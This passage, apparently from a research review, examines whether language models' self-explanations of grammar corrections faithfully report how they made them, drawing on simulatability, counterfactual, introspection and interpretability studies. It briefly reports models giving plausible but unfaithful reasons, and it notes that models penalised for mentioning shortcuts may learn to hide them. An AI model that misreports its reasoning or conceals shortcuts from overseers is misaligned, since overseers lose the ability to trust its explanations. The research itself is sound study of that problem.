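The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The formula assumes that the context affects the response only through the choice of target. Suppose that the context leaves two candidates, "cat" with a probability of 0.6 and "kitten" with 0.4, and that the speaker says "mat". Suppose also that people who mean "cat" say "mat" with a probability of 0.02, and people who mean "kitten" do so with a probability of 0.001. (All these numbers are invented.) The probability that the target was "cat" is then

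(0.6 × 0.02) / (0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.001) ≈ 0.97

This calculation uses information about errors but doesn't identify their source, because the 0.02 is a total over every way of ending up with "mat" instead of "cat". If 0.015 of it comes from speakers who choose "cat" and get the first sound wrong, and 0.005 from speakers who choose the word "mat", then a failure at the sounds level is three times as likely as a failure of word choice. If the two numbers were swapped, a failure of word choice would be three times as likely, but the total would still be 0.02 and the probability that the target was "cat" would still be 0.97. A model could learn such totals from pairs of errors and corrections, and become very good at recovering targets, without learning how the totals divide between processing levels.

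## Whether an explanation reports what the model did

A model that changes "The cat meow" to "The cat meows" may give the explanation "I added the -s because 'cat' is singular." The rule is correct, so the explanation would score well under the usual methods. But the explanation is also a claim about why the model made the correction, and the model could have made it for another reason, such as "cat meows" being a more common word pair than "cat meow".

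Researchers can test a model's explanation without looking inside the model by checking whether it helps an observer predict the model's other answers, whether changing the factors it cites changes the output, and whether the model explains itself better than an outsider could. Self-explanations are fairly good at helping observers predict answers. There is weaker evidence that they draw on knowledge an outsider lacks, and the main study of grammar found no such evidence.

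### Plausibility and faithfulness

An explanation is plausible if it convinces a reader, and faithful if it matches what caused the output. If a model corrected "cat meow" to "cat meows" by relying on common word pairs, then "I added the -s because 'cat' is singular" is plausible but unfaithful. "I added the -s because 'cat meows' is a common phrase" is faithful, though it doesn't state the grammar rule a teacher would look for.

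Self-explanations tend to be very plausible. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, attribute this partly to training that rewards coherent and helpful answers, and partly to models' tendency to agree with their users. They cite studies in which people found explanations persuasive even when the model's answer was wrong. Plausibility also depends on the reader's expertise. A language learner may accept "the verb is in the subjunctive" because it sounds technical, while a linguist would notice if it were false. But even the linguist can't tell from the wording what caused the correction.

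*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. Causal faithfulness requires the answer to depend on the written reasoning. A researcher could test it by inserting a mistake into the reasoning and checking whether the correction changes. Explanatory faithfulness only requires the explanation to reflect how the model decided. An explanation written after the correction can be faithful only in the second sense.

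### Predicting the model's other corrections

*Self-CTRL* (2026) adopts the view that a good explanation helps an observer predict how the model will treat related inputs. In its example, a model explains that it refuses a request if and only if the request contains the word "bomb". This would be a silly policy, but if the explanation is accurate, an observer can predict exactly when the model will refuse.

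The same idea works for corrections. A model that changes "The cat meow" might be matching the verb to its subject or to the nearest noun. Both methods produce the same correction here, but they can produce different corrections in longer sentences.

| Sentence | If the model matches the subject | If it matches the nearest noun |
|---|---|---|
| The dog bark | Adds -s | Adds -s |
| The cat near the dogs meow | Adds -s | Makes no change |
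| The cats near the dog meow | Makes no change | Adds -s |

An explanation that the model looked at the subject misleads the observer if the model then leaves "The cat near the dogs meow" uncorrected.

Observers can often guess a model's answers without any explanation, so what matters is how much the explanation adds. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the improvement in accuracy by the largest improvement possible and call the result the normalised simulatability gain:

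gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If observers predict 75% of the answers correctly without the explanations and 80% with them, the gain is 0.05 / 0.25, or 20%. A gain of 100% means that observers predict every answer correctly with the explanations, and a negative gain means that the explanations misled them.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, mostly on yes-or-no questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. Each model answered a question and explained its answer. Five models acting as observers then predicted its answer to a similar question, which usually differed in one or two details, such as the patient's age. Across 7,000 pairs of questions, the explanations eliminated between 11.0% and 36.5% of the observers' mistakes, depending on the model tested.

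These are averages, and some explanations misled observers. For about 6 to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive on and said it was avoiding active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

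It also made surprisingly little difference which model wrote the explanation. Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models and from 35.0% to 33.2% for the Gemma 3 models. Self-explanations were better in all five families, but the other models' explanations still provided 88 to 95% of the gain. Observers therefore learned mostly about reasons for such an answer that any capable model could have provided.

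No published study appears to have applied this test to corrections. Disputed usage would suit it better than textbook grammar, because an observer who knows English can already predict that a good model will correct "The dog bark". If observers are right about 98 of 100 such sentences without the explanation and 99 with it, the explanation removes 50% of their errors, but that is only one sentence. Models may differ over "The team play well", which is normal in British English but not in American English, or over the plural verb in the Spanish "Habían muchas personas", so the observer could learn something new from an explanation.

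Corrections are also free text, and Mayne and colleagues consider extending their measure to free text an open problem. A simple way around this would be to ask observers only whether the model will change a particular word. Using people as observers, as in part of *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), would be closer to how teachers and learners use explanations.

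Even a high gain would not establish how the model made its corrections, because different processes can produce the same pattern of answers. For example, an observer who believed Claude's false claim that it had carried the 1 would still predict its sums correctly.

### Changing what the explanation names

If an explanation attributes a model's answer to a particular word, researchers can change the word and check whether the answer changes. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had models design the change themselves. Each model first classified a text, for example as a positive or negative film review. The researchers then had it edit the text as little as possible to reverse its answer, and classify the edited text. They counted the edit as faithful if the answer reversed.

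The study tested ten models with between 1 billion and just over 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The share of successful edits rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Larger models also more often edited the words that human annotators had marked as evidence.

Asking the models to name the key evidence before editing made their explanations more plausible but less faithful. The edits became smaller and closer to the human annotations, but they reversed the models' answers less often.

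If asked for the smallest edit to "The cat meow" that would make it leave the verb alone, a model could propose "The cats meow". The edit passes if the model then leaves "meow" unchanged. But almost any competent model would do so because the edited sentence is grammatical, and a model could propose the edit from knowledge of grammar alone. "The cat near the dogs meow" is a better test because it separates two explanations of the same correction.

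Another method is to remove the word that the explanation names. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) had models judge the sentiment of a short text and name the word that mattered most, then blanked out that word. This changed the answer of a 7-billion-parameter model in only 12.4% of cases.

The 12.4% figure is low partly because many texts contain several clues. "I hate this awful weather", for example, still sounds negative without "hate". The researchers also blanked out each word in turn to find the one that most affected the model's confidence. Removing that word changed the answer in 34.2% of cases, so 12.4% should be compared with roughly 34% rather than 100%. The model still often named the wrong word, but less often than the raw score suggests.

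Both methods consider only what the explanation mentions, so a model could do well by mentioning everything. A fair test also has to penalise it for naming things that had no effect. Cheah and colleagues do this by inserting a word or phrase into the input and recording whether the answer changes and whether the explanation mentions the insertion. In their example, the input describes Jordan staying late to finish a colleague's report, and the model answers that he wanted to help. If inserting "secretly" changes the answer to "he wanted to take the credit", a faithful explanation should mention "secretly", but if the answer stays the same, it should not.

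The score is the correlation between the two facts over many examples. It is 1 if the model mentions exactly the insertions that changed its answer, and 0 if it mentions every insertion or none. For corrections, a researcher could insert "near the dogs" into "The cat meow" and check whether the model mentions the phrase only when it affects the verb.

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that existing tests, many of which alter the input, are unsuited to self-explanations. They give three main reasons.

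- The same model can give different answers to the same input, so a changed answer may be due to chance.
- Models are sensitive to trivial changes such as a missing comma, so a changed answer may have nothing to do with the meaning of the edit.
- Models can fall back on what they learned in training. Some still detect a sentiment after researchers have removed every word that expressed it.

Chance is the easiest of these problems to deal with because researchers can repeat the test. Mayne and colleagues did so for two models and calculated how well an observer would do if they always knew the model's most likely answer. For Gemma 3 27B, that observer's gain would have been 91.0%, compared with 34.9% from the model's explanations, so chance explains only a small part of the shortfall.

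Studies of corrections have to treat sensitivity to small changes differently. A missing comma shouldn't affect a judgement of sentiment, but it may be the error a corrector should notice. Edits can also add errors. Changing "A cat meow" to "A cats meow" removes the clash between noun and verb but creates one between "a" and "cats", and a model that now rewrites the sentence may be responding to either change. A careful study would test unrelated edits of the same size for comparison.

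It is harder to rule out that the model fell back on its training, particularly for common phrases. A model that has read "the cat meows" thousands of times may restore it from very little input. Sentences with rare or invented nouns, such as "The wug meow", would make this less likely.

Researchers can also test the measures of faithfulness themselves. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) edits what a model has learned so that one of two explanations should be faithful and the other unfaithful, then checks which one each measure scores higher. This check depends on the edits having worked. They appear to have worked well for simple facts, but for analogies the edited model assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation in fewer than half of cases.

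### Do models know their own grammar?

Another model's explanation can do as well as the model's own on the tests of prediction and editing. The question of privileged access is whether a model has special knowledge of itself. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates the idea with hunger. You know you are hungry without observing yourself, while other people have to infer it from what you do or say.

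*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested this for grammar. It compared models' answers to questions about a sentence with the probabilities the same models assigned to it. The study used 21 open models with between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters, none of which was specially trained for the task.

The materials were 1,048 minimal pairs, such as "A moon emerges" and "A moon emerge", from a standard test set and from articles in a linguistics journal. For each pair of sentences S₁ and S₂, the researchers measured the model's preference in two ways. The direct measure compares the probabilities:

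ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

The other measure, ΔMeta, uses the model's answers to questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" The model answers "1" or "2". Models may favour whichever sentence comes first, so the researchers asked each question of this kind in both orders and took the average:

ΔMeta = ½ × [log P("1" | S₁ first) − log P("2" | S₁ first) + log P("2" | S₁ second) − log P("1" | S₁ second)]

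Suppose a model assigns "A moon emerges" 20 times the probability of "A moon emerge". ΔDirect is then log 20, about 3.0. Suppose the model also chooses "A moon emerges" with a probability of 0.9 when that sentence comes first and 0.7 when it comes second. ΔMeta is the average of log (0.9 / 0.1) and log (0.7 / 0.3), about 1.5. Both numbers are positive, so the grammatical sentence scores higher on both measures.

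The models usually preferred the grammatical sentence, both in the probabilities they assigned and in their answers. But the two measures agreed only weakly, with a kappa of about 0.25, so the answers are not simply reports of the probabilities. Suppose that each measure is right for 85% of the pairs. They would agree on about 75% by chance, and with a kappa of 0.25 they would agree on about 81%. When the probabilities favoured the ungrammatical sentence, the answer would do so only about a third of the time.

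Even if the link is weak, the answers of a model with privileged access should match its own probabilities better than they match another model's. But this could also happen without privileged access, because a model is more similar to itself than to any other model. The comparison therefore requires models that are nearly identical. Some of the models in the study differed only in the random numbers from which their training started, and others were versions of one model with and without training to follow instructions.

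Song and colleagues compared every model's answers with every model's probabilities on 294 pairs of sentences, leaving out pairs on which nearly all the models agreed. The correlations never exceeded 0.25. A model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than those of its near-twins or other models in the same family. The correlation was lower only between unrelated models, by about 0.03. After the researchers allowed for similarity between models, a model's answers matched its own probabilities slightly less well than expected.

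They then repeated the test with a simpler task, choosing the more likely next word. They used Wikipedia and news articles, as well as nonsense sentences and random strings of words, which have no right answer that all models could have learned. Again, models had no advantage in predicting themselves.

The study is good evidence that these models answer questions about grammar from general knowledge of the language, which nearly identical models also have. Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger or closed models might do better. Since all the correlations were low, the study could also have missed a small advantage.

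String probability is also an imperfect measure of a model's grammatical knowledge, because it depends on the message as well as the grammar, and minimal pairs only partly solve this. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier applied to a model's internal states separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than probability does, and that the classifier's scores correlate only moderately with probability. A model's answers might therefore draw on an internal representation of grammaticality that its probabilities reflect poorly, which the study by Song and colleagues would not detect.

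They also didn't ask for explanations. But if a model has no special knowledge of which sentence it prefers, it probably has no special knowledge of why.

### Evidence for and against privileged access

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) report the best-known positive result in *Looking Inward*. They trained a model to predict features of its own answers, such as whether it would continue a series with an even number. They then trained a second model on the same facts about the first. On new kinds of question, the first model predicted these features more accurately than the second model did. Llama 3 70B was 17 percentage points more accurate at predicting itself than GPT-4o, a generally stronger model, was at predicting it.

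This contradicts the grammar study less directly than it seems to. Before training, the models predicted their own behavior no better than always guessing the most common answer would. Song and colleagues also point out that Binder and colleagues did not control for similarity between models, so part of the advantage may come from differences between Llama and GPT-4o. The ability was also narrow, and the models failed to predict features of long outputs such as stories.

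Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may predict a feature of its answer by working out the answer internally and then reading off that feature. For "The cat meow", this would let a model predict that it will write "meows", but not explain why.

How much a positive result proves depends on the definition of introspection. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) describe an experimenter taking a sleeping person's temperature. If the sleeper wakes up, reads the thermometer and correctly reports a fever, the fever caused the report, but the report isn't introspection because anyone could have read the thermometer. They propose that a model introspects only if it learns about its internal state more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less.

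One experiment tested whether four models could judge their own temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. Each model wrote a sentence and then judged whether its temperature was high or low. Whatever the real setting, the models nearly always answered "high" if they had been asked for a crazy sentence and "low" if they had been asked for a factual one. They were no better at judging their own temperature than another model's.

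A correct explanation of a visible edit is almost no evidence of introspection, because the model can work out the explanation from the text, as any outsider could. After a model corrects "The cat meow" to "The cat meows", both sentences are in its context, so it can compare them, find the added -s and supply the rule.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, also require that the report depend on internal states that can't be worked out from the input, and that it come from a process that represents those states. A program that prints "my state has changed" whenever some internal number passes a limit would report accurately, but it would not be monitoring itself in this sense.

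Singh and colleagues re-examined two kinds of experiment that seemed to show introspection. In one, researchers sort sentences into groups according to the model's internal states, and the model learns from examples to predict the groups. A simple classifier given only the input words predicted the groups as well as the model did. When Singh and colleagues formed the groups in a way unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always choosing the larger group.

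In the other, researchers add the internal pattern for a concept such as "bread" to a model's calculations and ask whether it detects an injected thought. Some models do so fairly often, with very few false alarms. But Singh and colleagues also told models, in an ordinary prompt, that they were obsessed with a concept. Two models that had detected injections often reported this as an injection too. They still failed to tell the prompt from an injection when each had its own answer option. The models may only have detected that something was unusual.

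Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, interpret similar results more generously, as real but very limited introspection. At the best injection point, their version of Qwen detected 54% of injections (excluding garbled responses) and raised no false alarms in 30 trials without an injection. But it seldom identified the injected concept, and 75% of its wrong guesses were "apple".

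If grammar works in a similar way, a model might detect that a sentence is odd without access to what makes it odd. It could then give the most familiar reason, such as subject-verb agreement. This is speculation, but if it is right, wrong explanations of unusual errors should tend to cite the most common textbook rules, which can be tested.

The small advantage of self-explanations in Mayne and colleagues' study is the best evidence that privileged access contributes to ordinary explanations. Part of this advantage may come from written reasoning that outsiders did not see, but the Gemma models, which produce no such reasoning, still had an advantage of 1.7 points. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions, but is not universal or reliable.

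### Training models to explain themselves

If models don't explain themselves faithfully by default, developers may be able to train them to. Correct explanations to train on are hard to find, because they have to be true of the particular model. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, get them from experiments. They change something in a model or its input, record the effect, and train a model to predict it. In one task they replace part of the model's internal state while it completes a sentence. In another they remove a hint such as "Hint: A" from a multiple-choice question. The table shows how often different models exactly predicted the effects on Qwen3 8B.

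| Model making the prediction | Changed internal state | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3 8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Training made a large difference, and the model learned to predict itself better than Llama learned to predict it. Li and colleagues interpret this as privileged access. A third task, in which models learned to describe which inputs activate particular features (internal patterns) of Llama 3.1 8B, complicates that interpretation. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 out of 100, ahead of Qwen's 70.3. But the closely related Llama 3 8B scored 77.0, and an instruction-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 77.1. As in the grammar study, the advantage seems to come from being similar to the model being described, so a closely related model can do just as well.

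The trained model also describes the original model, which the researchers kept fixed, rather than itself after training. Such descriptions are useful for studying a model, but they are self-explanation only in a loose sense.

Doi and colleagues trained models to name the words that had the most measured influence on their answers. For the model with 7 billion parameters, the share of named words whose removal changed its judgement of sentiment rose from 12.0% to 30.0%, close to the roughly 34% for the most influential words. Training on correct answers to the task had almost no effect, so the improvement came from the explanations. Some of the improvement carried over to other styles of explanation and other tasks, but a few scores fell. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the larger model's edits reversed its answer 19.2% of the time after training, down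 from 24.3%.

Cheah and colleagues instead rewarded models for mentioning an insertion only if it had changed their answer. The correlation between an insertion's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation rose from near zero to as much as 0.66, and to 0.69 on a dataset that the models had not trained on. However, models that learned to mention random words mostly did not learn to mention a user's stated opinion when it had swayed them, or vice versa.

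They also found that after ordinary training on yes-or-no questions, models could judge fairly well whether an insertion had changed their answer, but still left the insertion out of their explanations. For corrections, it may therefore be better to ask "Would you have changed the verb if the noun had been plural?" than to rely on a free explanation.

Training could also make explanations less faithful. If developers penalise a model whenever its written reasoning mentions a shortcut, it may learn to take the shortcut without mentioning it.

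A developer could apply these methods to grammar fairly easily. A program could alter thousands of faulty sentences one word at a time, record which changes affect the model's correction, and reward explanations that name those words. The program would have to measure the effects on the model itself, because rewarding explanations that match a grammar book would train the model to give plausible explanations, whether or not they reported what it did.

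### A faithful explanation can be wrong about the speaker

A source explanation is about the speaker, so none of these tests can check it. Suppose a patient says "The mat meows", and a model changes "mat" to "cat" and explains, "The speaker chose 'cat' but got the first sound wrong, and I picked 'cat' because it sounds like 'mat'."

The second half is the model's explanation of its own correction. A researcher can test it by replacing "mat" with "rug", which sounds nothing like "cat", and running the model again. If the model now suggests another animal, or no correction at all, the similarity in sound probably did matter. If it still writes "cat", the verb alone may have been enough to produce the correction. Varying the sentence further would show whether an observer can rely on the explanation. Comparing the explanation with another model's would show whether it draws on information available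 only to the model that made the correction.

Whatever the results of these tests, the patient may have chosen the word "mat" by mistake, which would make the first half of the explanation false. The model would then have reported its own reasons accurately but misdiagnosed the patient. Alternatively, the patient may have got the first sound wrong, while the model inferred "cat" from the verb and added the diagnosis afterwards. The diagnosis would then be right but would have played no part in the correction.

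The tests can still help researchers study how a model reaches a diagnosis. If the model gives the patient's many nonword errors as its reason, a researcher can replace them with semantic errors and run the model again. If the diagnosis and the model's confidence stay the same, the model probably didn't use the nonword errors. The researcher still needs evidence about the patient to find out whether the diagnosis is correct.

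## How a model repairs a faulty sentence internally

Researchers can't tell for certain from a model's answers how it arrived at them, so they also measure and change its activations, the numbers its components produce as they process a text. These experiments have located several steps that a correction probably involves, such as joining the pieces of a misspelt word and matching a verb to its subject. But different teams studied these steps in different models, and none had a model write a corrected sentence and then compared its explanation with the internal steps that produced the correction.

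### Finding information and showing that the model uses it

The simplest method is probing. Researchers record a model's activations for many sentences and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property of each sentence from them, such as whether its subject is singular. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain the information, but the model may make little use of it. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) found near-perfect information about hazards in a model's activations during a safety-critical task, although the model's answers were much worse. They tried four ways of using internal information to correct the answers, and the best fixed only a minority of the errors.

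To show that a model uses some information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes. They can remove the information, or they can use activation patching, which replaces an activation with one recorded while the model processed a different sentence.

The two methods can point to different layers. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, gave models questions split into single characters. In Llama 3.2 3B, about a quarter of the original words could be decoded from the early layers and most of them from later layers, so a probe would point to the later ones. Removing the words from the activations sharply reduced accuracy on the questions when the removal started in the early layers. It had little effect when it started after most words had become decodable, apparently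 because the model had already used the words it needed.

*A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* repeats a common caution that patching shows what a component contributes in one experimental setup, not the model's whole procedure.

### Rebuilding a misspelt word

Suppose someone writes "a youneg swan". The word "young" is a single token in some models, but the misspelling may be split into two, "you" and "neg". At each token, the model can use only that token and the ones before it, so it can't put the word together until it reaches "neg".

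In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) looked for the rebuilt word inside Llama 2 7B. They took words that the model normally reads as one token and either split them or added a typing error, such as two swapped letters. At each layer, they checked which word in the model's vocabulary was closest to the activations of the last token. For words they had only split, the closest word was the original more than 80% of the time at the best layer, about halfway through the model. For misspelt words, the figure was about 40%, although 66% matched at some layer. Misspellings are harder than unusual splits, but the model often recovers the intended word without any instruction to correct it.

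A probe of the activations in the middle layers also distinguished words from nonwords with 89% accuracy. The nonwords were made by shuffling the pieces of real words. Scorers of aphasic naming errors start with this same distinction, deciding whether a response is a word. A model that calls "dat" a nonword may therefore be using information it has already computed.

In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) used patching to find out how the pieces come together. In each layer of a language model, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward part, made up of units called neurons, processes each token separately.

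The researchers split "poor" into "po" and "or", and "error" into "err" and "or". Llama 2 7B rebuilt "poor" well and "error" badly. Both words end in "or", so the difference has to come from the first piece, which affects the second through attention. When they replaced the attention output for "err" + "or" with the output from "po" + "or", the model built something close to "poor". Across 6,409 such pairs, replacing the attention output in the second layer alone closed 53% of the gap between failure and success.

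With pairs that share their first piece, such as "folder" and "food", the same replacement closed only 1% of the gap, while replacing the feed-forward output closed 53%. Attention therefore carries the earlier piece forward, and the feed-forward part combines it with the last one. Busigin and Pinter found this pattern in all twelve models they tested. But they used only correctly spelt words, so it is still unknown whether misspelt words go through the same steps.

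### Are there neurons for typing errors?

Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, searched for components that deal specifically with misspellings. Their models had to name a word from its definition, for example "cygnet" from "a young swan". The researchers inserted a random letter or digit into an important word of the definition. Because this also changes how the word splits into tokens, they made a third version with correct spelling but equally many pieces. They scored each neuron as

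score = activation with typo − max(activation when clean, activation when split)

The researchers called the top 0.5% of neurons "typo neurons" and switched them off. The table shows how often Gemma 2 models then named the right word. Clean accuracies start at 100% because the researchers kept only definitions each model could solve.

| Model and input | All neurons on | Random neurons off | Typo neurons off |
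|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, clean | 100% | 98% | 84% |
| 2B, one typo | 86% | 87% | 73% |
| 9B, clean | 100% | 99% | 93% |
| 9B, one typo | 93% | 96% | 90% |
| 27B, clean | 100% | 98% | 96% |
| 27B, one typo | 95% | 94% | 91% |

Switching off the typo neurons lowers a model's score about as much on clean definitions as on misspelt ones. Compared with switching off random neurons, it lowered the 2B model's score by 14 percentage points on both kinds of input and the 9B model's by 6. The 27B model's score fell by 2 points on clean input and 3 on misspelt input. Tsuji and colleagues conclude that these neurons also process general features of grammar or word structure. They add that their method can't distinguish neurons that repair a typo from neurons that the typo disturbs.

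The study's attention heads are even less convincing as repair components. In the two larger models, switching off random heads did more damage than switching off the supposed typo heads. The study is therefore weak evidence for a separate spelling corrector inside the model, and repair looks more like a by-product of ordinary text processing.

### What context contributes

Context matters little for scrambled words. Wei, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Word Form Matters*, scrambled the inner letters of long words, turning "relationship" into "relatinioshp", for example, and measured how similar three Llama models' activations for the scrambled word became to those for the original. Lightly scrambled words recovered almost completely by the last layer, while fully scrambled ones reached a similarity of only about 0.5, where 1 is a perfect match. Removing the rest of the sentence made little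 difference.

Tsuji and colleagues give context a larger role. They found many typo neurons in the middle layers, where earlier research suggests that models combine information from the whole text. This evidence is indirect, and Wei and colleagues tested the role of context better by removing it. But Wei and colleagues used words of at least ten letters, such as "relationship", which few other words resemble. Context should matter more for short words, since a misspelling such as "cst" could be "cat", "cost" or "cut".

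They also measured recovery at the scrambled word itself, before the model could use anything that came later. In "a youneg swan", the word "swan" can't affect the activations at "youneg". But "swan" can still help when the model writes the corrected sentence, because by then the model has processed the whole input.

Reading order matters even more for wrong words. In "The mat meows", "mat" is spelt correctly, so the model has no misspelling to repair, and the conflict first appears at "meows".

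In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, Li and Kim (2026) studied when language models detect grammatical errors, such as the one in "These dogs likes to jump". They calculated the average activations for grammatical and for ungrammatical sentences, and used the difference as a probe. In all 25 models they tested, the probes detected errors from the word where the sentence went wrong, but not from the word before it. Low probability alone did not explain the signal, since the probe's accuracy fell by at most about 3 percentage points when they trained it on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones.

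"The mat meows" is grammatical, though, so this signal may miss it. Probes that Li and Kim trained on grammar worked on only 11% of tests of other properties, such as plausibility and truth, compared with 56% of tests of grammar. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* likewise found that string probability separates plausible from implausible sentences better than a grammar probe does. A model may therefore detect a wrong noun mainly as an unexpected combination of words. If so, it could replace "mat" without representing the mistake as any particular kind of error.

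### Choosing the right verb form

Researchers understand subject-verb agreement in more detail. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) examines how Pythia 1B, a small research model, continues "The key to the cabinet" with "is" and "The keys to the cabinet" with "are". It traces most of this behaviour to 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten of the neurons respond to a plural subject. The attention head carries the subject's grammatical number to the point where the model predicts the verb, and the other eight neurons raise or lower the probability of each verb form.

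The researchers measured the model's preference for the correct verb as an agreement gap, G, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the correct verb's probability to the wrong verb's. G averaged 3.48, which makes the correct verb about 32 times as probable as the wrong one. They then tested the circuit in two ways.

First, they replaced its activations with their averages, which erases the information about number. The gap fell to 0.76, so the correct verb was only about twice as probable. The circuit's necessity is the share of the gap that disappeared:

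necessity = (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48 ≈ 0.78

Second, they gave the circuit the activations from the sentence with the opposite subject. The gap became −2.29, so the wrong verb was now about ten times as probable as the right one. Changing the subject itself would have moved the gap all the way to −3.48. Sufficiency compares the two changes:

sufficiency = (3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48) ≈ 0.83

This is strong evidence that the model uses the subject's number and doesn't just match the verb to the nearest noun. The result held up fairly well on sentences from Wikipedia, with a necessity of 73% and a sufficiency of 82%. The explanation "I matched the verb to its subject" would be mostly true of this model. It would be less true of the model's mistakes, which occurred when the nearest noun and the subject differed in number, as in "The key to the cabinets".

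However, Pythia was continuing correct sentences. A model that corrects "The key to the cabinet are" also has the wrong verb in its input and has to avoid copying it, which this experiment didn't test. The mechanism can also change while the behaviour stays the same. Early in training, Pythia already chose the right verb at least as often as it did at the end, but it relied on different attention heads.

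Models seem to use some of the same components for other languages. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) compared 29 languages in five families of models. The attention heads involved in agreement overlapped most among languages whose verbs change with the subject. English resembled those languages more closely in the third person singular, where its verbs take an -s. This makes it more plausible that findings about English agreement will carry over to the Spanish errors Portillo López began with, at least within one multilingual model.

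### What text models encode about sound

A model that corrects "a hour" to "an hour" could explain that "hour" begins with a vowel sound. This is a good test case because "hour" begins with a consonant letter and a text model is not trained on audio.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, examined the choice between "a" and "an" in small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. They trained a probe on words whose spelling and sound agree, such as "apple" and "banana". The probe then correctly classified 129 of 132 exceptions, such as "hour" and "university", across the three models. It used a single direction in the activations, which is a weighted combination of their values.

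To test whether the models use this direction, the researchers invented tokens that differed only along it. Moving a token towards the vowel end shifted the models from "a" to "an". Because the models had never encountered these tokens, they could not have memorised the right article for them.

A model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the next word. Kim and Lee showed that it has already predicted that word. Using the activations just before the article, they could identify the word after the article within five guesses about 90% of the time at the best layers. When they changed the part of the prediction that represents the word's sound, the model switched articles in 84 to 90% of cases. A corrected word can therefore influence a model's output before the model writes it.

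Kim and Lee then asked the models whether the invented nouns began with a vowel sound. The direction that controlled the article had only a weak and inconsistent effect on the answers. Kim and Lee conclude that choosing an article and answering questions about sound draw on different information.

The direction may represent "takes *an*" and not the vowel sound itself, because the researchers labelled words by the article that usually comes before them. Either way, the explanation "because it begins with a vowel sound" would correctly state the rule but wouldn't necessarily describe how the model made its choice.

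Text models do encode other facts about pronunciation. *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme* reports that a probe could recover some of a word's speech sounds from Llama 3.2's representation of its token. But *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models* (2026) finds that how a model splits text into tokens strongly affects what it learns about sound. In *Phonological Knowledge of Chinese Characters in Language Models* (2026), probes could easily decode a character's tone, but the models performed close to chance when judging differences in tone alone.

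A text model may have no stage at which it assembles speech sounds, but it can still have information about them. If its stated reason for replacing "mat" with "cat" is that the two sound alike, it could have used sound, spelling or both. Errors that sound like the target but are spelled differently, such as "bough" for "cow", would help show which it used.

### Do layers correspond to levels of language?

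If each level of language had its own group of layers, a researcher could identify the level of an error from the layer that detects it. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) seemed to find such an order in BERT, an early Google model. Probes recovered parts of speech from the earliest layers and, from successively later layers, sentence structure, the roles of participants ("who did what to whom") and which expressions refer to the same thing.

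Later work only partly supports the idea that syntax comes before meaning. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) partially confirms this order. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) cites evidence that models react to grammatical errors in earlier layers than to errors of meaning, and that violations of common sense often cause no reaction in the intermediate layers.

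*Amnesic Probing* (2020) removed information about parts of speech from one layer of BERT at a time. A probe could recover this information from every layer with more than 80% accuracy, but with ordinary input, removing it did the most damage in layer 11, near the end of the model. Information can therefore matter most in a later layer than the one where it first becomes easy to read.

The layers where a step happens also depend on the model's design. Busigin and Pinter found that models rebuild a word within one to five layers if they use a particular method to encode the relative positions of tokens, and within five to ten if they learn a separate code for each position. Tsuji and colleagues found many typo neurons in the early layers of Gemma 2 but in the late layers of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5.

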